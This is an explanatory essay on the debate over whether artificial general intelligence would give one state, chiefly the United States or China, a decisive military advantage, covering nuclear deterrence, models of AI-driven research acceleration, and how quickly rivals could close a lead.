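# Would Artificial General Intelligence Give One State a Decisive Military Advantage? Where the Two Sides Disagree

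## What the two sides claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some AI researchers, company heads and strategists believe that the first state to build it could gain a military advantage that no rival could resist, even one with nuclear missiles. Many scholars of war and deterrence doubt this, including some who expect AI to become very powerful. The debate is mostly about the United States and China.

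Proponents think AGI could plausibly give one state a decisive military advantage, while skeptics think this is very unlikely. Neither label implies a view on whether states should race to build AGI. Some of the best-known proponents want to prevent a race, and skeptics may still want their own country to lead in AI.

People's answers to this question affect what they want governments to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised on the US response to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on how much time the government had also depended partly on how they defined AGI.

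### The basic terms

Researchers define AGI differently. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, define it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set a higher standard, requiring performance that at least matches the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They also note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, deliberately uses the term for everything from current language models to machines far more capable than any human, because people have made revolutionary military claims about all of them.

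Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most strong claims about military dominance concern superintelligence, with AGI as the stage before it. Fearon objects that "vastly exceeds human capabilities" is more a placeholder than a definition, since nobody can describe in advance what such a machine would do, and he prefers to ask what it could not do.

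Takeoff speed is how quickly, in calendar time, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It determines how much a lead matters. Suppose one state is three months ahead. If going from human level to superintelligence takes ten years, the two states will have nearly equal systems throughout. If it takes six months, one state will for a time have something close to superintelligence while the other has the equivalent of a good human staff.

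The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Later writers often use "decisive military advantage" instead, and sometimes mean something weaker by it.

Any claim that one state could dominate the world has to account for nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return, for instance from submarines that the attacker failed to find. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can attack the other without expecting ruin, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this condition has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. He adds that military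 planners never stopped studying a disarming first strike, which would destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

### The proponents' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and that a state using them to develop weapons could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

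Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to gauge what such a lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. He estimates that the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce the same gap between great powers. Robots would then build more robot factories, so the leader would also have more of everything, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

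Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy doesn't cover the hardest case, a nuclear-armed rival, which he discusses separately. He thinks the leader could likely destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they fired. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons and command posts, and cheap interceptors would outnumber any surviving missiles. He is sketching what might be possible, without engineering estimates, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

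His confidence grows with the length of the lead. With a lead of a couple of years, he expects "complete dominance". With a lead of only months, he thinks a decisive outcome is plausible only if takeoff is very fast. The advantage would then come from the first superintelligent systems alone, mainly through hacking that shuts down the other side's forces. He does not take an American lead for granted, and expects China to compete by building more power plants and data centres and by stealing the algorithms.

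*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes two grades of advantage that AI-designed "superweapons" might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. The paper's examples are advanced drones, new electromagnetic-pulse devices and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's mercy. That would take something like a way to detect submarines throughout the ocean, a way to locate all mobile launchers, or a missile defence that stops any retaliation.

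Hendrycks and colleagues hold that dominance is possible in principle but that an open attempt at it would probably be stopped. They write almost entirely in terms of what AI "could" or "might" do. They compare a sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they advise against seeking that position. If a state saw a rival heading for a strategic monopoly, they argue, it would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think it already describes the situation of the leading powers.

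Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, often appears in the same list, but his claim is weaker. In an October 2024 essay quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and so reach an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the United States had no conventional equal, but Moscow could still have destroyed American cities. Taken literally, then, the superiority Amodei wants is compatible with rivals keeping a working nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman point out that Beijing and Moscow might not find that reassuring.

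Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND make a still weaker claim. Their February 2025 paper lists a "wonder weapon" among five problems that AGI might cause. Mitre summarised the paper for a US Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim could not strike back by cyber means. He offered it as something to plan for and gave no probability. Even if it worked, it would leave the victim's nuclear missiles in place. He also said that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first, which is closer to what skeptics say.

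### Two kinds of skeptic

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, rejects the idea that AGI will bring dominance because he does not think there will be any AGI. He puts the chance of its appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Jon Lindsay teaches cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech. His argument is philosophical and follows John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". Machines can observe a battlefield and fire weapons, but in Lindsay's view the judgement that connects the two depends on values and commitments, which only people have. He adds that AI companies and defence contractors profit from both hopes and fears about superintelligence.

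He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, which is a much higher bar than most. Someone could agree with him about such a system and still expect AI that meets Mitre and Predd's definition. His premise also doesn't establish that military dominance is a fantasy, because the proponents need machines that do research and engineering very fast, and the officers and politicians who own the machines could supply the values. Commercial motives are a fair reason to check the claims carefully, but they can't show that the claims are false.

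Other skeptics accept that AI could become very powerful but dispute what would follow. Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system would not free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, takes no position on whether AGI is near and expects its first owner to gain real but limited military advantages. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, told Rodriguez in a March 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that one state really could dominate its adversaries if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence. They consider it an open question whether AI will give any state that ability.

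This second group is easy to overlook. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) sorts the American debate into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think its first owner will keep a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread gradually through one industry after another. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. The scheme combines two questions, when AGI will arrive and what it would do. Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on the date, so he doesn't fit neatly into any of the camps.

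The distinction determines who needs to argue about the details. Someone who shares Lindsay's view doesn't need to ask whether AI could find submarines. Fearon, Weisiger, Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept the proponents' starting point, at least for the sake of argument, so they argue with them about factories, missiles and occupation.

### The argument as a chain

The proponents' texts rarely set out their case as a list of steps, but five claims carry it:

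1. Fast research: AI takes over much of the work of AI research and then of weapons research, so that decades of progress fit into a few years.
2. A lasting lead: rivals fail to catch up, steal the technology or wreck the project before the leader can use what it has.
3. Rapid production: the new designs become working weapons in large numbers.
4. A neutralised nuclear deterrent: the leader can destroy or block a rival's retaliation.
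5. Political control: military superiority turns into lasting obedience.

Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, name two conditions for the first developer to gain a decisive military advantage. First, its military capability has to increase extremely fast, because if it rose gradually, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity. Second, the new capability has to defeat existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. They also note that rivals who see early on where a project is heading can attack it before it succeeds, so the increase must come before anyone manages to interfere.

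The requirement of a leap covers fast research and much of what is needed for a lasting lead. The requirement about deterrents is the fourth link. The two authors do not list production or political control as conditions, partly because they ask about military advantage, which falls short of Bostrom's world domination. They also doubt that AGI short of superintelligence would give a state such an advantage. They write that a state might gain by spreading AGI through its economy, but that the gain would depend on how well it adopts AGI, with no special benefit to being first.

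Not every route to dominance puts the same weight on each link. Aschenbrenner's chapter contains at least three routes, and subnuclear dominance is a fourth, with a more modest destination:

| Route | Research speed | Lead needed | Production | Rival's nuclear deterrent | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden strike, mainly by hacking and small drone swarms | Extreme | Months | Small | Must fail | Needed |
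| Outclassing the rival with decades' worth of new weapons | Very high | One to three years | Large | Must fail | Needed |
| Outgrowing the rival's economy | High | Up to a decade | Very large | Must fail | Needed |
| Subnuclear dominance | High | Depends on the weapon | Depends on the weapon | Stays in place | Limited to what the rival will not risk nuclear war over |

Evidence that factories take years to build therefore counts heavily against the second and third routes but has little bearing on a sudden strike. If submarines are likely to stay hidden, that counts against any route that ends in control over a nuclear-armed rival, but it does not weaken the case for subnuclear dominance.

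The whole chain is also less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about 17 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and a proponent would reject the assumption of independence. On Aschenbrenner's account, the same machine researchers speed up weapons design, robotics and the search for submarines, so if the first link holds, the others are more likely to hold too. Skeptics like Fearon answer that more intelligence cannot overcome some obstacles. This disagreement about the links accounts for much of the distance between the two sides.

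### What "decisive" decides

Some of the disagreement is only about what "decisive advantage" means. Suppose one analyst says AGI would give China a decisive advantage over the United States. She means that AI-guided missiles could knock out American ships and bases in the western Pacific in the first days of a war, and that China would then take Taiwan. Her colleague replies that AGI would give nobody a decisive advantage. He means that China still could not invade the United States or impose a government on it, because surviving American submarines could destroy Chinese cities.

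The two analysts can both be right, because the first is talking about what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance and the second about what they call a strategic monopoly. Fearon comes close to holding both views. He accepts that better targeting could help a Chinese attack on Taiwan, at least until the other side adapts, but denies that AGI would much improve anyone's ability to take large territories from a nuclear-armed state.

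The Gulf War has the same ambiguity. The coalition decisively defeated the Iraqi army, yet Saddam Hussein governed from Baghdad for another twelve years. The war is strong evidence that a technological lead wins battles, but a state would have to do much more than win battles to meet Bostrom's definition.

Words like "plausible" and "unlikely" cause similar trouble, because a person who gives a strategic monopoly a 10 percent chance can truthfully use both. Fearon says that wonder weapons and a sudden shift in world power are not likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks, while Mitre says that they might happen and that the government should prepare. They disagree less about the facts than about how a government should respond to a small chance of something terrible.

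### The exchange from 2023 to October 2026

Skeptics had published part of their answer before the proponents' case became famous. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argued that advances in AI would probably not make a disarming first strike possible, and Fearon later built on his analysis. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey from the same year in which 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

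Aschenbrenner's essay followed in June 2024 and Amodei's in October. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman replied in December that the assumptions behind such a race were reasons to avoid it, because a weapon that could defeat any rival would give rivals a motive to attack before the weapon was ready.

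The nuclear question became central in the spring of 2025. Mitre and Predd's paper appeared in February and *Superintelligence Strategy* in March. On 26 March, Goldstein and Salib (2025) asked in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* whether AGI would break the system of deterrence that had kept the superpowers from war for 70 years. In April, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack.

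Most of the academic replies came later that year. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article was published in 2025, Fearon's chapter appeared in September, and Lindsay and Weisiger both published on 24 November. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND volume as Fearon, raised a difficulty for both sides, which is that a state may attack because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is close to a disarming capability.

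The argument was still unresolved in 2026. In June, Pimpale restated the proponents' case more narrowly, arguing that a large gap in AI capability could put nuclear deterrence at risk. In October, Rendall and colleagues presented both the fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers and Fearon's reply to it, without taking a side. They thought that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. They also quoted President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

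## How fast AI would improve once it does its own research

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of military progress in less than a decade depends on AI first becoming far better than it is now, and quickly. Proponents expect that speed to come from AI that does AI research. Better AI would find better ways to train AI, which would produce still better AI, in a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow.

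Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, mostly economists, show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI doing its own research need not improve ever faster. Each discovery may be harder to make than the last, so that even a growing number of machine researchers only keeps progress steady. Research may also stall for lack of something AI can't supply, such as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps getting faster even if nobody adds people or chips from outside. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

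The argument for a decisive military advantage requires far less than infinitely fast progress. It may not even require self-sustaining acceleration, because a single jump to ten times the old pace would support the argument nearly as well if it lasted several years.

### A model with one key number

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in March 2025 that AI able to do all AI research could set off a burst of progress through better algorithms and data, without new chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated how large the burst would be in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

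Their reasoning starts from software efficiency, which is how much a developer can get out of a given stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. The key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative research effort is all the research that people and machines have done so far.

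Suppose the hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the workforce, so the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1.2 this ratio is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last and progress accelerates. At r = 0.8 the ratio is 1.19, so progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

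The table applies this formula to ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, on the assumption that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 74 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 10 months |

Over the few years that matter to a military planner, progress speeds up gradually as r rises past 1, though writers on the subject often treat r = 1 as a sharp line between an explosion and a fizzle. Raising r from 1.0 to 1.2 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain by eleven months. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, and it doesn't depend on r. If the first doubling took a year, the same gain would take more than six years at r = 1.2.

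The formula also can't hold forever. With r fixed at 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 28 months, so at some point the software must run into limits. Davidson and Houlden estimated those limits from interviews about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. Discussing the paper on the internet forum LessWrong, one of the authors called these estimates "especially speculative". He accepted a critic's point that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's simulations allowed, which would raise the odds of a really dramatic explosion.

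Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A "year of progress" here means the recent annual improvement from chips and software combined, although in their scenario software alone has to deliver it. Any growth in computing power would add to that progress.

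Davidson and Houlden illustrate the upper end with a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what a million-fold improvement would bring. A developer might start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, and end with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in the specific numbers.

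### What the estimates of r rest on

AI has not yet done all of AI research, so researchers estimate r from the years when humans did it, by comparing how fast software efficiency grew with how fast research inputs grew. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. The same is true of AI, where the leading companies' staff has been doubling or tripling each year and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing a little more than threefold.

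Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled each year. For software, they use a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year, so efficiency also tripled. The ratio of the two growth rates, r, is therefore 1.

That neat result depends on which estimate of software progress they plug in, and they list several. Keeping their figure for research effort and changing only the software figure gives these values:

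| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 |

So the published estimates fit either a loop that dies away or one in which each doubling takes 30 percent less time than the last. The 10-fold estimate dates from February 2026. Research effort may have been growing faster than threefold in the period it describes, in which case the r of 2.1 is too high. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that an earlier review of such evidence found that r could be above 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields.

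The lower figures come from work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that many algorithmic advances yield much larger gains in large models than in small ones. This counts against the idea of an explosion on fixed hardware. If new algorithms reach their potential only in ever larger training runs, a developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing will soon have ideas that it can't use. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones.

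### Whether experiments would hold research back

In Forethought's model, research effort is proportional to the number of AI researchers. Skeptics of a software explosion object that AI research also requires experiments, which need chips. On their view, even a million brilliant researchers sharing one small data centre would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Proponents answer that better thinking can replace some experiments. A good researcher picks the most promising ideas, designs careful tests and runs them on small models first. Skeptics reply that researchers must eventually test an idea at close to full scale, because methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one.

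Economists can reduce this dispute to one number, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. It measures the percentage by which a company would raise its computing power per researcher if researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and Whitfill and Wu show that extra AI researchers can then raise total research effort only up to a ceiling without more computing power. In that case, there would be an intelligence explosion only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

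They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. In the simplest version of their analysis, the elasticity of substitution between the two was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

They then repeated the analysis with one change, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A software explosion therefore looks all but ruled out on this analysis, though it looked possible on the first.

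The same history produces both answers because the price of computation fell while frontier models grew. The price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much computing power that wages shrank as a share of research spending, as we would expect if computing power could replace researchers. But the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, and the companies kept paying for these experiments, as we would expect if their research depended on them.

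Neither estimate is strong evidence. The analysis has 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and some of the wage data come from job postings and salary websites. The figures for research computing power are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

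The data also end before AI did much of the research, so they show how human researchers and chips combined. If AI researchers were better than people at predicting the result of a large experiment from a small one, a company could get more out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's calculation assumes that AI researchers would be no better at this than people.

Human labor, like the supply of chips, can limit how fast AI research goes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that unlimited computing power could achieve while humans still have to do some of the research tasks. The ceiling depends on the share of tasks that AI can do and on how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another (the elasticity of substitution). With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the tasks could raise research capacity to at most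 four times that of the human staff alone. The ceiling is 100 times at 90 percent automation and 10,000 times at 99 percent. This gives skeptics a good reason to doubt that partial automation will set off an explosion. But because the ceiling rises so steeply as the last few tasks are automated, a long period of moderate speed-ups would be poor evidence that the speed-up will stay moderate.

Even with every task automated, progress might come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that runs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power at the start, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to do best where answers are easy to check, for instance in making code run faster on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast.

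### What AI was contributing by September 2026

The calculation with r assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. To assess the present situation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much a gain in efficiency improves AI's capabilities and by how much that improvement increases research effort. Progress sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In past data, doubling software efficiency raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

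They estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by about half, which would help but would not sustain the acceleration by itself.

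The 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, since people are poor judges of their own productivity. The staff's work is also only one input to research, so doubling their output does not double research effort. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

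The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort only threefold, the threshold drops to about 7 percent. Anthropic would then be above it according to the staff's own estimate of their productivity, but still below it according to METR's survey. Cunningham and colleagues draw the safest conclusion, that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

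Several measurements from 2026 support the second half of that conclusion:

- Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for its models of 2025.
- Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
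- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It used its own models to make the ratings.

All of these come from companies describing themselves, and none of them measures how fast AI is improving. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure could also weaken the proponents' case, because it means that research effort, properly counted, has recently grown much faster than before. If software efficiency has not sped up to match, r is lower than it looked.

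METR's time horizon is closer to a direct measure of AI's abilities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. But in May METR warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had by then reached. The measure could easily have missed a further acceleration in the summer of 2026.

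Forecasts differ widely too. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave an 8 percent chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since a system that can build its successor may not do so faster than people would.

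### Which abilities would accelerate

AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check answers by itself, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress where researchers need real-world data. One of their examples, a set of breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, falls between the two.

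A narrow acceleration could help a state that hopes to win by a sudden cyberattack, at least if it has a good copy of the target's software. Hacking is close to programming, and an AI can try an attack on the copy and see at once whether it worked. The acceleration would do less for a state that wants to outclass its rival with new aircraft and sensors, because engineers have to build and test those. Three years of AI progress in one year would therefore not necessarily bring three years of weapons progress.

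A narrow acceleration might still turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on tests could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help it in every field.

### Why the speed matters to strategists

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress happens and becomes an advantage faster than states whose nuclear forces are newly at risk adapt. If it does, there will be periods in which one state is vulnerable and its rival might be tempted to act.

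Suppose a state learns that AI has made its missiles easier to find, and it needs two years to hide them better. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, the state has to keep ahead of two years of progress. Under Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, it would face more than three years' worth of progress at that pace in the first year alone, and in their more extreme case, more than ten. By the time the state finished, AI might already be able to find the missiles in their new hiding places.

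This could happen even without a fast takeoff, because states can be very slow to respond. Winter-Levy mentions research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to respond to American submarine tracking between the 1960s and the 1980s. The United States had an advantage for part of that time, but never one large enough for a disarming strike.

The danger of a fast takeoff also depends on whether the threatened state can see what its rival is doing. Winter-Levy points out that a state could use AI to get more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and its rivals might not notice. If it filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence system, they would see the work under way and have time to respond. A fast takeoff is therefore most dangerous where a state can gain an advantage through better software alone.

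Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive gradual progress in AI. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", and she wants governments to take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely. Winter-Levy believes some obstacles would remain, because the laws of physics would still apply and armed forces would still have to test new systems and rewrite their plans, which usually takes much longer than inventing the systems. He adds that leaders might hesitate to risk their country's safety on an untested machine. He says no one can know how long such delays would last.

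Delays of this kind affect both sides. A slow bureaucracy holds up the state that needs to protect its missiles as well as the state with the better AI. The defender still has one advantage, because many of its countermeasures need no advanced technology and the attacker has to get nearly everything right.

When AGI arrives and how fast it then improves are separate questions, so Fearon's indifference to the date does not show that speed is unimportant. AGI could arrive in 2045 and become superintelligent within a month, or arrive in 2027 and improve slowly for decades. Fearon's main reasons for doubting that a disarming strike would work hold at any speed, since no state could rehearse one against the real target. But in Kreps and colleagues, the editors summarise his claim as applying to a "well-postured" nuclear adversary, meaning one already using the defences open to it, such as decoys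 and communications kept off any network. A state that prepares early has little to fear from a sudden takeoff if Fearon is right about those defences, but one that waits for evidence of danger could be caught before it has built them.

Speed might be good for stability. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't tell what their rivals have and may miscalculate, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast. If the leading state's progress is mostly software running inside its own data centres, a fast takeoff could leave its rivals more confused than a slow one would.

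### Which readings should move each side

AI companies could settle much of the argument about speed with data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI.

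The most useful experiment on the bottleneck would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If they expected almost no gain from doubling the researchers alone, that would support the skeptics' objection about experiments.

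People who doubt a fast takeoff should change their minds if software efficiency starts to grow clearly faster at a company whose staff and chip supply are growing no faster than before. A controlled study showing that each new model adds at least 15 percent to total research effort per index point would also be strong evidence. So would rapid gains in fields where computers can't check the answers, because they would suggest that the acceleration extended beyond AI research.

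Proponents should lower their estimates if companies hand most of their research to AI and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, or if the gains turn out to be mostly in tasks with little room for improvement, such as making existing code run faster. Slow progress while humans still do a tenth of the work should lower those estimates much less, because automating the last tenth could matter more than automating the rest.

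The other half of Winter-Levy's comparison can be judged by how long nuclear-armed states take to fix weaknesses they already know about. If they take ten years, even a takeoff that Forethought would consider slow could leave them exposed.

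## How long the leader would stay ahead

Fast research gives a state an advantage only until its rivals have the same results. Rivals can discover the results independently, buy them, copy them or steal them. Some parts of a lead in AI are much easier to copy than others.

### What a lead is made of

The most visible part is the model itself, a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who steals the file can run it on suitable chips without knowing how its developer made it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, while the best American models are closed, so customers can use them but never see the weights. American companies also publish some weaker models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that Chinese developers are free to build on these, even though they can't easily buy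 the chips that trained them.

A developer can copy some of the abilities of a better model, even a closed one, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation. Ideas spread even more easily. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), cites OpenAI's o1, a model that did better the longer it reasoned. He thinks the announcement alone, with one graph of this effect, made such systems much easier for others to build.

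ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind the leader. The developers can adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and they can train on the same specialised data for less money. They also learn secrets through spies, researchers' blog posts and conversations at parties in San Francisco.

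Chips are much harder to copy, and the United States restricts their sale to China, although smuggling weakens the controls. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Talent is more evenly spread. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work.

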